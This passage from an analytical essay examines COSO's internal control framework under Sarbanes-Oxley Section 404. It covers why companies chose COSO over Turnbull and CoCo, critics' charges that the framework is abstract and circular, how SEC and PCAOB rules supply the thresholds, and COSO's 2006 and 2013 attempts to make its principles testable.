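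The IMA wanted to move the American rules in the same direction. It blamed the choice between "effective" and "ineffective" for "tens of thousands of hours of acrimonious debate". Under its proposal, management would state that it had a reliable system for finding serious deficiencies and reporting them to the audit committee and the auditor. The auditor would give an opinion on that system, perhaps as a grade from A to D.

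Without a public verdict, though, an investor cannot easily tell a company with sound controls from one whose directors hope to fix serious failings next year. British investors may have minded this less because, as ICAEW noted, company law gave them greater rights than American shareholders had. They could put pressure on a board they distrusted in other ways.

### COSO's answer in 2006

In July 2006 the SEC asked why most companies, including foreign ones, had chosen COSO's framework over others such as Turnbull. COSO (2006) replied that every framework in the world emphasizes the same things: understanding an objective, understanding the risks to it, creating controls to reduce those risks, giving people the information they need, and monitoring whether the controls work. It said some frameworks focus more on objectives and others on specific control activities. COSO offered to work with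 other organizations to harmonize the frameworks.

Even critics of COSO largely agreed that this was true of Turnbull. The IMA found "very few real differences" between the British categories and COSO's. In a second letter to the SEC that September, ICAEW (2006) called both Turnbull and CoCo "generally aligned" with COSO.

The description fits CoCo less well. "Understanding an objective" is vague enough to cover both COSO's 1992 position and CoCo's, although they disagreed on whether setting objectives is part of control. COSO's answer also addressed only the frameworks' content. Two boards could examine the same five subjects and tell shareholders very different things, depending on whether they had to publish a conclusion.

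### What companies said they used

In January 2006 CFO magazine asked finance executives which frameworks they used for internal controls. Gupta, in a survey for the IMA published that September, asked a narrower question about controls over computer systems. Respondents to both surveys could give more than one answer.

| Framework or standard | CFO poll, all controls | IMA survey, computer controls only |
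|---|---|---|
| COSO's 1992 framework | 82% | 44.2% |
| COBIT, a framework for managing information technology | 33% | 51.7%, and 9.7% used a shorter version |
| Auditing Standard No. 2, the PCAOB's rules for control audits | 28% | Not listed |
| The AICPA's older auditing standards on control | 13% | Not listed |
| ISO 17799, an information security standard | Not listed | 3.8% |
| Other | 2% | Not listed |
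| Uncertain | Not listed | 19.3% |

CFO's poll labeled its first row "COSO" and had no row for Turnbull or CoCo, so anyone who named either would be among the 2% who answered "other".

The poll also shows that COSO influenced daily work less than its 82% suggests. Three-quarters of the executives relied on something in addition to COSO's framework or instead of it. More than a quarter used the auditors' own standard, presumably to predict what their auditors would look for, and one executive told the magazine that "the biggest factor is pleasing your external auditors."

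According to the IMA, almost all the companies that used COBIT for their computer controls told the SEC that they had assessed their controls against COSO's framework, and did not mention COBIT. Its research also found that some audit firms did not insist on a specific, visible evaluation against COSO's criteria. A count of filings therefore measures which framework companies name, which may not be the one that guided their work.

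Later sources are less exact. Protiviti reported from SEC filings that a "strong majority" of companies had moved from COSO's 1992 edition to the 2013 one, but that compares two editions of the same framework. ICAEW's *Internal control effectiveness* (2019) said that the "vast majority" of companies reporting in the United States used COSO, but gave no number.

### Why companies chose COSO

Almost 40 members of the Hundred Group, which represents the finance directors of Britain's largest companies, had shares registered with the SEC. Their boards already knew Turnbull, and the SEC accepted it. If managers had simply picked the framework they knew best, these companies would have used Turnbull in the United States as well.

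The Hundred Group (2006) told the SEC that managers of most foreign companies "felt compelled" to accept COSO's framework. It cited pressure from external auditors and American companies, and the wider use of COSO's framework and supporting guidance. The IMA reported that the major accounting firms had shown very little willingness to support any other framework for Section 404 work, even for companies based in Britain or Canada. Both groups had complaints about auditors, but their accounts agree and explain why companies abandoned a framework they already knew.

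Auditors preferred COSO partly because of official endorsement. The SEC called all three frameworks suitable, but ICAEW counted 43 specific references to COSO in the PCAOB's Auditing Standard No. 2 and none to Turnbull or CoCo. An auditor who used Turnbull would have had to work out how each of those passages applied. The standard probably strengthened an existing preference, since Ferrara had predicted COSO's dominance soon after the 2003 rule, before the PCAOB issued the standard.

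The audit firm Grant Thornton (2006) gave the SEC a more favorable explanation, that COSO's framework was the best available. The firm wrote that no other framework had improved on it for financial reporting. This is hard to reconcile with COSO's statement that all the frameworks share the same core. Grant Thornton also conceded that the 1992 text gave too little detail on how to apply its principles, though it thought most of the alternatives gave even less.

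Comparability is a good reason for everyone to use one framework, but not a reason for that framework to be COSO's. Grant Thornton thought that more frameworks would confuse companies, and the Hundred Group saw no clear benefit in developing others equivalent to COSO's, but ICAEW welcomed competition. None of these groups reported that investors had asked for a single framework. Comparability more plausibly explains why companies stayed with COSO once most others had chosen it.

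Fear of litigation is a plausible reason for COSO's dominance, but there is less direct evidence for it. The Hundred Group asked the SEC for a "safe harbour" from liability for managers who followed its guidance, and COSO noted that some people wanted rules detailed enough that nobody would question their decisions. Managers with such worries would naturally prefer the framework that nearly everyone else used. But the Hundred Group did not list litigation among its reasons for accepting COSO.

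Companies therefore seem to have adopted COSO mostly because of their auditors and the example of other companies. Its dominance is weak evidence that it produces better assessments than the alternatives, because few companies could compare them.

### What became of CoCo and Turnbull

CoCo did not become the standard choice for control reports even in Canada. Canadian regulators decided that managers of listed companies should begin making formal statements about financial controls in 2006, but rejected an American-style audit of those controls. According to the IMA, the Canadian institute had not encouraged companies to use CoCo for these statements.

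The Turnbull guidance had more influence. ICAEW told the SEC that Hong Kong had drawn on Turnbull's approach for its own requirements. According to ICAEW's *Turnbull report*, Britain's Financial Reporting Council concluded in 2011 that the guidance was "still broadly fit for purpose", but replaced it in September 2014 with wider guidance on risk management. Boards continued to review their controls every year and report on the review.

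By 2019, parliamentary hearings and record fines had led some people in Britain to call for explicit statements on the effectiveness of internal control, perhaps on the American model. ICAEW warned against simply adding the American rules to the British ones, saying that other countries had tried this with very limited success.

The 2024 edition of the UK Corporate Governance Code took a middle course. For financial years beginning in 2026 or later, boards are expected to declare whether their material controls were effective at the end of the year, or explain why they have not done so. The declaration covers operational and compliance controls as well as financial ones, so boards have to decide what "effective" means for risks that Turnbull's defenders thought no objective standard could measure.

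## The case that the framework is too abstract

Critics of COSO's framework argue that it does not provide an objective standard of effective control, even for financial reporting. Turnbull's defenders doubted that anyone could write one for other areas. COSO's critics complain that the framework never states how much control is enough, defines effectiveness circularly, has no scale for measuring control, and covers fraud and information technology in too little detail. Most were writing about the 1992 text or the 2006 guidance for smaller companies, and the 2013 revision answers some of their complaints.

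The framework has been called too abstract despite the length of its 1992 manual. According to CFO magazine, the manual ran to 353 pages, although 203 of them were "Evaluation Tools" that some managers mistook for part of the framework.

### The critics and their interests

Several of the critics had a competing method to promote. Tim Leech, who wrote *COSO ― Is “it” fit for purpose?*, was chief methodology officer at Paisley Consulting, the IMA's partner in developing a rival framework. CFO reported that Leech had been working on that framework since 1986, six years before COSO published its own. Parveen Gupta, the accounting professor who ran the IMA's survey, was helping the IMA form an advisory panel for it. In a May 2006 letter, the IMA (2006) told the SEC that COSO's 1992 framework was not "fit for purpose" for Section 404 and offered its own framework as a remedy, without reporting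 any trial of it.

These interests matter little when a critic is arguing about COSO's wording, which anyone can check, but more when the critic appeals to private experience. Leech and Gupta (2005) told the SEC that assessors given the same circumstances often graded deficiencies differently. They said their "field tests" confirmed this but gave no figures.

### How long is a long string?

COSO's guidance for smaller companies calls control effective if all five components work well enough to give management "reasonable assurance" of reliable financial statements. In a 2006 commentary published soon afterward by IRMI, a publisher of risk and insurance guidance, Matthew Leitch argued that this is like defining a long piece of string as one whose length, measured from end to end, is sufficient. The definition explains what to measure but not how long the string has to be. Leitch concluded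 that, despite thousands of words about effective control, COSO had not defined it.

Leitch found the same gap in each of the guidance's principles and used the principle on policies and procedures as an example. Under that principle, a company should establish policies on reliable financial reporting, communicate them throughout the company, and have procedures that lead people to carry out management's directives. The table shows Leitch's questions beside what COSO wrote in 2013 under the corresponding principle, Principle 12.

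| Leitch's question | What the 2013 text offers |
|---|---|
| How many policies must there be, covering how much of financial reporting, and in how much detail? | No minimum. Policies may even be unwritten if the practice is long-standing and well understood, though COSO expects formal documents when an outside party will review them. |
| Who needs to know about them? | A partial answer. Managers of the unit where the risk lies must have clear responsibility, and competent people with enough authority must perform the controls. |
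| How often must people comply? | No rate. They should act on time, "as defined by the policies and procedures" that the company itself wrote. |

The 2013 text is clearer about who should do what, but it still does not state how much compliance is enough. In the earlier example of late reviews, the reviewer signed 28 of 40 journal entries on time. Two assessors could agree on all the facts and still disagree on whether 70% was acceptable, and nothing in Principle 12 would show that either was wrong.

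COSO deliberately left open how much risk is acceptable. Some commenters on the revision wanted the definition to require that controls reduce risk to an "acceptably low level". COSO refused because this might pre-empt management's judgment and be too restrictive for some objectives. COSO also treats risk tolerance, meaning how much variation in performance a company will accept, as a precondition of internal control rather than part of it. An assessor therefore has to use another source to determine how much risk is acceptable.

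Leitch's comparison is slightly unfair, because "sufficient" has a meaning once the purpose is known, just as a string can be long enough to tie a particular parcel. In financial reporting, the SEC's definition of a material weakness provides the purpose and a rough threshold for sufficiency. In operations, management usually decides both.

The charge is still a criticism of the framework itself, and it applies to the revised version too. It also applies to any standard that relies on words such as "adequate" or "reasonable", including CoCo and Turnbull, and to the critics' own proposals. Leech and Gupta wanted assessments to focus on "residual risk", the risk that remains after controls are applied, and on whether management and the audit committee found it acceptable. They expected this to end many unproductive arguments with auditors. But the proposal does not state how much risk is "acceptable"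 either, and it would leave much of that decision to the managers whom the controls are supposed to restrain.

### When COSO tried to be concrete

The Evaluation Tools were the most concrete part of the 1992 manual. They included tables that listed the control objectives for each major business process, with possible controls beside them. Leitch (2005), in *Why the COSO Frameworks Need Improvement*, argued that the tables were still too abstract to be reliable because they described business processes without the systems and people involved.

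Billing may pass through half a dozen computer systems, and data can go missing in any transfer between them. A matrix that treats billing as a single process does not show whether anyone checks those transfers. The matrices also list the same control in several places, often in different words, so a company cannot easily use them to list its controls. Leitch rewrote several matrices with the controls sorted by type and reported large gaps every time, though the article gives no examples.

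This criticism mostly concerns the way people used COSO's work. The matrices were illustrations, but auditors and companies in a hurry to comply with Section 404 copied the format. The templates COSO published with the 2013 edition avoid this problem by recording conclusions about components and principles instead of individual controls, but this makes them even more abstract. COSO also warns that the templates do not include the legal criteria for judging the severity of a deficiency.

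### A definition that goes in a circle

Under the 1992 text, as COSO later restated it, a company can judge its control over financial reporting effective if its board and management have reasonable assurance that it prepares its published statements reliably. The same text defines internal control as a process designed to provide reasonable assurance. The test is therefore circular, because control is effective when it gives reasonable assurance, and the definition explains reasonable assurance only as the result of effective control.

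If the 1992 test is read literally, control could be judged effective at one company and ineffective at another with identical controls, only because the first company's finance chief is more confident. The word "reasonable" should prevent this, but the test does not explain what makes confidence reasonable.

The 2013 text still contains both parts of the circular definition. COSO writes that an effective system provides reasonable assurance, and that when a company determines its system to be effective, its directors and senior managers have reasonable assurance. But COSO now also provides seventeen principles for judging whether a system is effective. If a company's board does not oversee internal control, the company fails Principle 2, however confident its managers are. An assessor can discover this from board minutes and interviews without first deciding whether anyone's assurance is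 reasonable.

The principles mattered less in the first public draft of the revision. SAP's *How to assess the effectiveness of internal control* (2012), a blog post about that draft, quotes its question of "to what extent" the principles were present and functioning. If a principle was not present and functioning, management could judge whether the component had failed too. After further comments, COSO made clear that every relevant principle must be present and functioning.

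The SAP post instead recommended reducing the whole assessment to one question, whether the system provides reasonable assurance that the organization will achieve its objectives. This would keep assessors focused on the purpose of control and discourage box-ticking. However, it would also make the test circular again, because it would remove the part that an assessor can check independently.

The 2013 revision therefore answers much of the circularity charge. It leaves open how far the components must reduce risk, since the requirement is still an "acceptable level". For financial reporting, the prudent-officials test and the PCAOB's standards give reasonable assurance a meaning from outside the framework. A principles-based standard can be vague without being circular, so COSO could have avoided the circular drafting in the 1992 text.

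### Points and weights

Leech preferred the approach of the Malcolm Baldrige award, an American prize for organizational quality. Leech and Gupta told the SEC that the award's examiners score a company on several dimensions instead of declaring its quality program effective or ineffective. The company can see from its scores where it could improve. COSO's framework has no points or weights for an assessor to use, and the 2013 revision did not add any.

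Gupta similarly told CFO magazine that COSO's framework is like a lifestyle guide for a healthy heart. It is helpful, he said, but specific cholesterol counts would be more useful for determining a particular patient's health.

A cholesterol count helps a doctor because researchers have followed many patients and know roughly how the risk of heart disease rises with it. A control score of 640 would mean little unless someone had similarly compared companies' scores with later errors in their accounts. Neither Gupta's remark nor the Baldrige comparison provides that evidence.

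An unsigned commentary in Compliance Week came closer to proposing a check against results. It argued that the SEC should also have required a framework to produce reasonably reliable conclusions, and it treated restatements of audited accounts as the error rate. Restatements are worth studying but are a poor measure on their own, because effective controls can miss an error and a company with serious weaknesses may, by luck, never restate.

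Weighting the principles could also hide a serious weakness. Suppose each of the seventeen principles were worth 10 points, and a company earned full marks on sixteen but none on fraud. It would score 160 out of 170, or 94%, but its controls would still be ineffective under COSO's 2013 test, in which one failed principle is enough. A scoring system would need a similar rule to prevent a high total from concealing the failure. The framework does lack a scale, as do many principles-based standards, but this is a defect only if it makes assessors' conclusions less reliable.

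### Several teams, the same facts

Consistency is the more serious part of Leech's argument. *COSO ― Is “it” fit for purpose?* says that a framework can pass the SEC's measurement test only if it leads several teams with the same facts to reasonably consistent conclusions. The chapter maintains that COSO never designed its framework to do this.

This is a fair reading of the SEC's rule, and it is right to hold the facts constant. Two audit teams at one company may disagree because one happened to sample the worst month of the year, which is not a flaw in the framework. If they disagree on the same facts, the cause is more likely to be the criteria or how the teams understand them. But Leech sometimes demanded more than the rule does. In their 2005 letter, Leech and Gupta complained that nobody could "unequivocally" conclude, on a consistently repeatable basis, that controls were effective.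 The SEC requires only reasonable consistency, so occasional disagreement over a borderline case would not break its rule.

Leech and Gupta also predicted that similarly trained people would disagree when they applied COSO's framework to the same facts, and wrote that they believed this "can be empirically proven." In support they cited a Nasdaq survey in which companies complained that each audit firm had its own definitions and methods and that the firms tried to outdo one another to be safe. Those complaints concern how audit firms worked in the first year of Section 404, and the firms may also have been interpreting the PCAOB's standard differently, so the complaints do not isolate the effect of COSO's text. In the IMA's survey, only 19% of respondents strongly believed that the framework could produce a high degree of consensus, but that survey, like the Nasdaq survey, collected opinions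 and did not test whether people applying the framework agreed.

The 2013 edition does not include a consistency requirement. Its seventeen principles should help by giving different teams the same subjects to consider, but each team must still judge severity for itself. The framework's wording therefore makes Leech's charge plausible, but only a comparison of actual assessments can show how large the problem is.

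### Fraud and information technology

The charge that the framework is incomplete is easier to test. *COSO ― Is “it” fit for purpose?* noted that companies often turned to the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners or the AICPA for help with fraud, and to COBIT for computer systems. The IMA added that nearly a quarter of its respondents had not assessed the fraud risks of their industry, yet apparently believed they had followed COSO. Because fraud and weak computer controls can both make accounts materially wrong, the critics concluded that the framework left out factors that could change the result of an assessment.

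A framework can require a company to consider fraud and leave the methods to a specialist manual, so the use of other guides does not by itself show that the framework is too abstract. The SEC's test is whether the framework omits a relevant factor, and COSO maintains that the 1992 edition did consider fraud, though less prominently. The stronger evidence is that companies could skip fraud and think they had complied. Those companies are partly to blame, but a clearer text would have made the mistake harder to make.

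The 2013 edition is clearer because fraud and technology controls each have a principle of their own. COSO's points of focus for fraud include incentives, pressures and opportunities to alter records. COSO also updated the text because many companies had moved from mainframes that processed data in batches to mobile systems that work in real time.

Neither principle gives detailed instructions. A speaker quoted in FEI Daily's *Better get brisk assessing your fraud risk* stressed that Principle 8 does not prescribe a method such as interviews, workshops or data analysis. Companies that want more detail can use the *Fraud Risk Management Guide*, which COSO publishes with the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE). The need for a separate guide shows that the framework is general, but the criticism that it omits fraud and technology is no longer valid.

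Leech also found the 1992 text incomplete in ways the revision only partly fixes. He considered unethical senior employees the greatest risk to reliable accounts, followed by finance staff who lack the necessary knowledge, and wrote that the text gave few specifics on how to evaluate controls over either risk. Principles 1 and 4 now address integrity and competence directly, but an assessor still has to decide how much of each is enough. Leech also listed the competence and integrity of outside auditors as a major risk. He may have been right, but auditors are not part of the company's internal control, so it seems unreasonable to fault the framework for leaving them out.

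### The yes-or-no conclusion

The IMA accepted that the 1992 framework had "stood the test of time" as a description of good internal control. It mainly objected that the framework could not guide managers and auditors to a "binary conclusion", either effective or ineffective. It also told the SEC that the framework failed two of the four tests of suitability, consistency and completeness. Leech's chapter faulted it on all four, so even critics who worked together disagreed about how unsuitable the framework was.

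In CFO magazine, Leech compared the framework to a book on the principles of grammar, which may be accurate but does not tell a teacher whether a fourth-grader's essay should pass. One respondent to the IMA's survey called COSO "very vague and non-specific" and complained that even training classes could not answer the auditors' questions.

The SEC is partly responsible for this problem. In 2003, eleven years after COSO wrote the framework, the SEC required a yes-or-no conclusion and set the threshold itself by ruling that one material weakness makes controls ineffective. But COSO shares the responsibility, because the 1992 text also allowed controls to be judged "effective". In September 2006 COSO agreed that managers should have their own assessment guidance.

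The IMA's criticism is weaker against the 2013 edition, under which a single failed principle is enough to make internal control ineffective. The edition gives less guidance on how to decide whether a principle has failed. COSO could have set a more mechanical test, such as failing any company whose staff miss more than 5% of their deadlines for important controls. Such a rule would have been easier to apply consistently, but a company could have passed even if the one review its staff missed was of the year's largest false entry.

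## The case for principles completed by judgment and other rules

COSO sees the same fault in fixed rules generally, since a company can satisfy them and still miss what matters. In its September 2006 letter, COSO urged the SEC not to give managers a checklist or anything else too prescriptive. Companies differ in their business, their surroundings and the ways their accounts could go wrong. A jeweler, for example, may need a daily stock count that would be pointless for a law firm. COSO therefore wanted managers to choose controls, and ways of checking them, that suit their own companies.

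### A critical mass of independent directors

COSO's example was the board of directors. In its 2006 guidance for smaller companies, COSO called for the board to oversee financial reporting and expected it to have a "critical mass" of independent directors, meaning directors who are neither part of management nor beholden to it. COSO deliberately set no number. It wanted enough independent directors to take effective action, and thought that number would vary by company.

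Suppose COSO had required four independent directors. A chief executive could give the seats to old friends who meet the formal definition of independence, attend two short meetings a year and approve whatever accounts they see. That company would pass without any real oversight, while another might fail with three independent directors who question the finance chief every month and are prepared to replace the auditor. Damman (2007), in *Comments on SEC File Number S7-24-06*, argued that audit committee members should be independent of management in fact as well as in appearance, and that their pay should not depend on the company's results. Counting directors would not show whether a company met either condition.

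COSO had also seen people misled by relying on a percentage. Companies with many sites often chose which ones to examine by the percentage of important accounts they would cover. COSO's board members observed that this approach could ignore foreign operations, weak local management and places internal auditors seldom visit. For example, five large factories might account for 80% of a company's sales, while false figures are most likely to come from a small subsidiary abroad.

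These examples show that a number is not enough, but not that it is useless. COSO could have required at least two independent directors and also asked whether they did their job. It did set one minimum in the same guidance, expecting at least one member of the audit committee to have financial expertise. Leitch's question about the long piece of string also applies to "critical mass." Two assessors could agree that two of a company's seven directors are independent but disagree about whether two is enough. They could at least examine evidence, such as minutes showing whether those two ever changed a decision.

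### Several texts, one standard

COSO's defenders argue more persuasively that nobody has to judge financial controls by the framework alone. The SEC (2006) made this point most clearly that December, when it proposed guidance for managers. It treated COSO's framework as a definition of an effective system of control, and its own guidance as a method for evaluating one. Three months earlier, COSO had sent a letter asking the SEC to explain what it meant by reasonable assurance and to help companies determine how much "control is enough".

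On this view, the criteria for a control audit consist of several texts that managers and auditors use together.

| Question | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|
| Which subjects must the assessor consider? | COSO's components and principles |
| What counts as an error in the accounts? | Accounting rules |
| How large must an error be to matter? | Materiality |
| How likely must such an error be for the company to fail? | The SEC's definition of a material weakness |
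| How should management reach its conclusion? | The SEC's 2007 guidance, or another reasonable method |
| What evidence does the auditor need, and which framework must the auditor use? | The PCAOB's auditing standard |

Managers and auditors can use accounting rules and materiality to evaluate controls because Section 404 covers only financial reporting. COSO's letter loosely described a material error as one that would make a difference to an informed user of the accounts, and called this the right basis for evaluating controls. Damman complained that the SEC's proposal never defined a material error, and offered a similar test based on a reasonable person's judgment. Neither test contains a figure, so managers and auditors have to work one out for each company. The PCAOB tells auditors to plan the control audit with the same materiality considerations as the audit of the accounts, so they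 cannot apply a looser threshold to the controls.

A company with a material weakness cannot call its controls effective. Managers took the definition of a material weakness from the auditing literature until the SEC's *Amendments to Rules Regarding Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2007) added one to the SEC's rules. Some commenters wanted a higher threshold than a "reasonable possibility" of a material misstatement. One suggested a likelihood above 50%, under which a company could have a 40% chance of missing a material error and still call its controls effective. The SEC refused because a higher threshold would have raised doubts about what "effective" meant and whether reasonable assurance was becoming weaker.

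The SEC also kept quarterly accounts in the definition, although most commenters on this point wanted it to cover only annual ones. A company can therefore fail a control audit because of a weakness that threatens only a quarterly report.

### Management's method and the auditor's evidence

Under the SEC's final guidance for managers, issued in June 2007, management begins with the ways the accounts could become materially wrong. It then identifies controls that address those risks and gathers evidence that the controls work. It needs more evidence where an error is more likely or where the control is more likely to fail, for instance because it depends on difficult judgments.

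Management does not have to document every control. If one check at head office would catch any material error in interest expense, management can leave the other interest controls out of its documentation. In a small company, managers who supervise the controls every day may already know enough to judge them, but in a company with several layers of management, someone independent of the controls would ordinarily need to test the riskier ones.

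Many commenters on the proposal wanted more detail, including sample sizes and documentation rules. The SEC declined because it thought such detail would create "bright line" approaches and lead managers to concentrate on following instructions instead of looking for risks. Consumer groups and the credit rating agency Moody's worried that companies would abuse the flexibility by carrying out poor evaluations. The SEC replied that concentrating on the riskiest areas would make evaluations better. That depends on whether managers identify those areas honestly, which is a good reason for an auditor to check.

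The PCAOB's standard ranks tests of a control by how much evidence they ordinarily provide. Asking employees about the control provides the least, followed by watching them perform it, inspecting the documents and performing the control again. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. The auditor also has to test the control directly and cannot infer that it works from the absence of errors in the accounts.

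The auditor should use the same framework as management. Otherwise the two could reach different conclusions simply because they measured the controls against different criteria. If they share a framework, any disagreement should be about the evidence or how to apply the framework. They do not have to use the same tests, and the SEC expects their methods to differ, because managers see the controls every day while auditors have to be independent and skeptical.

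### From a missing review to a verdict

Suppose a company sells hospital scanners, and under accounting rules its contracts allow it to record a sale only after it has installed the machine. An accountant reviews the contracts at the end of each quarter and holds back any sale still awaiting installation. The accountant leaves in October, and nobody takes over the review before the financial year ends on December 31.

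1. **The error.** If the company records a sale in December but installs the scanner in January, it overstates the year's revenue. Accounting rules settle this.
2. **Its size.** Management and the auditor judge that an error of $5 million would matter to investors. The company shipped $12 million of scanners in the last two weeks of December, so it could have recorded up to $12 million too early.
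3. **Other controls.** Following the SEC's guidance, management looks for another control that would have caught the error. The finance chief compares each quarter's sales with a forecast, but investigates only differences above $15 million. The SEC gives credit for a substitute only if it is precise enough to catch a material misstatement, so this one does not help.
4. **The evidence.** The auditor, who also uses COSO's framework, asks who reviewed the December contracts and then inspects the files, which show no review after October. The auditor repeats the review and finds that the company recorded every sale in the right year.
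5. **The pass mark.** The correct accounts do not settle the matter, because severity depends on what could have gone wrong. Management and the auditor conclude that, without the review, there was a reasonable possibility of recording at least $5 million of sales too early. The company has a material weakness.

Management must therefore report that its controls were not effective. It cannot call them effective "except for" the contract review, because the SEC prohibits such qualifications. The auditor must give an adverse opinion on the controls, but can still give a clean opinion on the accounts.

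The result could change with one more control. Suppose the installation team sends a list of unfinished jobs every December 31 to the finance department, which removes those sales from the year's revenue. If tests show this control works, the missing contract review is still a deficiency but probably not a material weakness, and management could call the controls effective.

Some cases would remain difficult. If the company had shipped only $6 million of scanners in late December, nearly all of those sales would have to be wrong for the error to reach $5 million. Assessors might disagree about whether that is a reasonable possibility, but a specific event is easier to argue about than whether the company has "enough" control.

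### Does the framework still measure anything?

None of the figures that decided the scanner case came from COSO. A critic could reply that the SEC's pass mark and the auditing standard provide the measures, so the words "based on criteria established in" COSO's framework add little to an auditor's opinion.

The PCAOB's texts give this reply some support. Its first standard for control audits, which the SEC published in 2004, defined effective control over financial reporting as the absence of material weaknesses, without mentioning any of COSO's components. The PCAOB had based its directions to auditors on COSO's framework, but expected auditors to be able to apply them with any other suitable framework, since it should cover the same general themes. If auditors can switch frameworks and keep the same test, the choice of framework probably decides few verdicts.

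Companies' behavior also supports this view. Commenters told the SEC that auditing standards had in many cases become the de facto standard for management's own evaluation, and CFO magazine's poll suggested the same.

Leitch (2007) extended his criticism of COSO's definition to the SEC's proposal. He argued that even with the new guidance, the amount of work and the verdict would depend on "negotiation rather than definition". He wanted the SEC and the PCAOB to rely more on numbers. He pointed out that some regulators already set precise standards for the accuracy of bills, and that a company can measure a system's error rate by running test transactions through it.

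Leitch was right that the other texts do not remove the need for judgment, since none of them sets a figure for materiality or for a "reasonable possibility". For several years the texts were also not fully consistent with one another. The SEC said in a footnote to its 2007 guidance that its threshold for a material weakness was not meant to change any framework's definition of effective control. COSO removed most of the inconsistency in 2013 by deferring to the SEC's categories of deficiency.

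Measured error rates would be useful for routine work such as billing, where a company processes thousands of similar transactions, but they would help much less with an unusual estimate or a dishonest executive. If 9,999 of 10,000 test invoices are correct, the company has learned a lot about its billing software but little about whether its chief executive could order someone to record a false sale.

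The combined texts are therefore a better rebuttal to the criticism that control audits have no usable standard than to the criticism that COSO's framework is vague. Under them, assessors have a fairly specific question to answer, but much of that specificity comes from the SEC, the PCAOB and the accounting rules.

### What the framework adds

COSO's main contribution is to make assessors look beyond individual accounts. An assessor who started only with the figures might test invoices and bank reconciliations for months without asking whether the directors understand the accounts or how the company pays its senior managers. The SEC requires management to evaluate both the controls over particular figures and the company-wide elements that its chosen framework calls for. If management finds a whole component ineffective, such as risk assessment or monitoring, the SEC considers it likely that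 internal control is ineffective too.

The PCAOB similarly requires auditors to evaluate the control environment in every control audit. The auditor should assess whether the way management runs the company supports good control, whether top managers have sound ethical values, and whether the board or audit committee oversees financial reporting. Auditors would still have this duty if their reports no longer mentioned COSO, because the auditing standard now includes it. But the PCAOB based its first standard on COSO's framework, so the framework influences auditors more than the wording of their opinions suggests.

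The framework also helps assessors connect deficiencies that share a cause, such as the poor training in COSO's manufacturer example. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider deficiencies together if they affect the same component of internal control, even if they affect different accounts.

COSO does not claim that a good control environment is enough. It acknowledged in its letter that a company can hire good people and still make material errors in processing transactions or estimating costs. The SEC likewise thought management was unlikely to be able to address a particular risk with indirect controls like these alone. Assessors can usually do less testing elsewhere when the control environment is strong, and have reason to do more when it is weak.

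The control environment is also the hardest part to measure. The PCAOB accepts that documentary evidence of management's philosophy and operating style may not exist. Materiality is a poor guide too. COSO noted that companies had restated their accounts for amounts probably too small to matter in themselves. Some of those restatements showed that managers were unethical or did not understand accounting, which most investors would want to know. COSO's framework directs assessors to such problems, but the other texts give them less help in judging how serious these problems are than in judging how serious a missing contract review is.

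The framework matters more at companies exempt from the auditor's attestation, where the PCAOB's standard for control audits does not apply. Their managers still have the SEC's guidance and its threshold for judging control effective, but they must rely on their chosen framework for the company-wide elements that effective control requires, including oversight of the managers themselves.

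## Attempts to make the principles testable, from the 2006 small-company guidance to 2026

Managers who have to judge integrity, competence and board oversight depend heavily on the wording of COSO's framework, and COSO has tried several times to make that wording more specific. Its first major attempt, the June 2006 guidance for smaller public companies, divided the five components into twenty principles. Extra detail does not always make a principle easier to test. If a principle calls for a code of conduct, an assessor can check that the code exists but still has to decide how many breaches are too many.

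### The 2006 guidance

The SEC asked COSO for the guidance because smaller companies were complaining about the cost of Section 404. In a commentary for IRMI that August, Leitch wrote that most people thought compliance cost smaller companies more in proportion to their size.

COSO produced three volumes. Rittenberg, Martens and Landes, who all worked on the project or sat on COSO's board, described them as a summary for directors and top managers, a set of principles with examples from real small businesses, and a collection of evaluation tools. The examples cover problems typical of small companies, such as dividing duties among a few employees. Many of the tools are questionnaires that a company can edit.

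Under each principle COSO listed "attributes", which describe more specifically what an assessor should expect to find. The principle on integrity shows how they work:

1. **The principle.** Top managers in particular develop sound ethical values, and people understand them. These values set the standard of conduct for financial reporting.
2. **The attributes.** The company states its values clearly, monitors whether people follow them, and deals with departures promptly and appropriately.
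3. **The controls.** Management chooses these. In a company of 60 people, the chief executive might explain the rules to each new employee in person and ask the finance staff twice a year about pressure to change figures.
4. **The evidence.** The assessor might look for a written statement of values, notes of those conversations, and a record of what happened when a sales manager backdated an order.

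At each step the assessor gets a better idea of what to look for. Rittenberg and his co-authors also insisted on evidence, writing that if management and an auditor have to attest to a control, management cannot just say that it performed the control. But an assessor still cannot tell from the attributes whether a warning was an "appropriate" response to the backdated order, or whether two conversations a year were enough. A control also had to reduce risk to an "acceptable level", and COSO again left management to decide what that level was.

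Rittenberg and colleagues said companies should not treat the twenty principles as a checklist. But they also called each principle essential to its component, and COSO supplied questionnaires based on the principles, so a cautious manager could easily have concluded that it was safest to answer every question.

### Leitch's forecast

John Morrow of the AICPA predicted in the Journal of Accountancy's *Financial Reporting* (2006) that managers and audit committees of small companies would find the guidance "invaluable". According to Leitch, the companies were unhappy with it. The guidance did not directly address their complaints about audit fees, and some thought it so vague that it might create more work. On August 9 the SEC again postponed the small companies' Section 404 deadline.

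Leitch argued that COSO could not have relaxed the requirements for small companies even if it had wanted to, because it never specified in the principles how much control was enough: "You can't lower the bar if it hasn't been set." The examples had a similar flaw, since COSO did not specify how small a company had to be for each example to be suitable.

Leitch also forecast that the guidance's list of principles would make audits longer and more complex and raise the standard of control that auditors expected, because auditors usually add new guidance to their checklists without removing anything. He thought managers would defer to their auditors because few managers were sure what all five components meant.

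Leitch expected the guidance to hurt larger companies too. Doug Prawitt, an accounting professor who had worked on it, said at a conference that SEC representatives had been unhappy when he publicly called it useful for large companies. Leitch suspected that the SEC representatives had seen the same danger he had. Seven years after the guidance, COSO gave companies of every size a similar list.

### From twenty principles to seventeen

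Most of the 2013 principles have a counterpart in the 2006 list. COSO combined several pairs, such as the principles on organizational structure and on authority. It dropped the principle on management's philosophy and operating style and added principles on accountability and significant change. It also broadened the wording, because the 2006 principles covered only financial reporting and the new ones also had to cover operations and compliance.

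This made the new principles useful to more organizations but less precise. The 2006 guidance called for people "competent in financial reporting", which an assessor can compare with the accounting problems a company faces. The 2013 principle calls for competent people in general, so the assessor has to determine what competence is needed from the company's objectives.

### The auditors' objections to the draft

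In its first public draft of the revision, dated December 2011, COSO kept the attributes, which later became the optional points of focus. COSO also explained that a principle could be present and functioning within a "range of acceptability". The Center for Audit Quality (2012), a policy group for auditors of public companies, replied that COSO had not explained how to set this range or given examples of it. Different users might therefore reach inconsistent conclusions.

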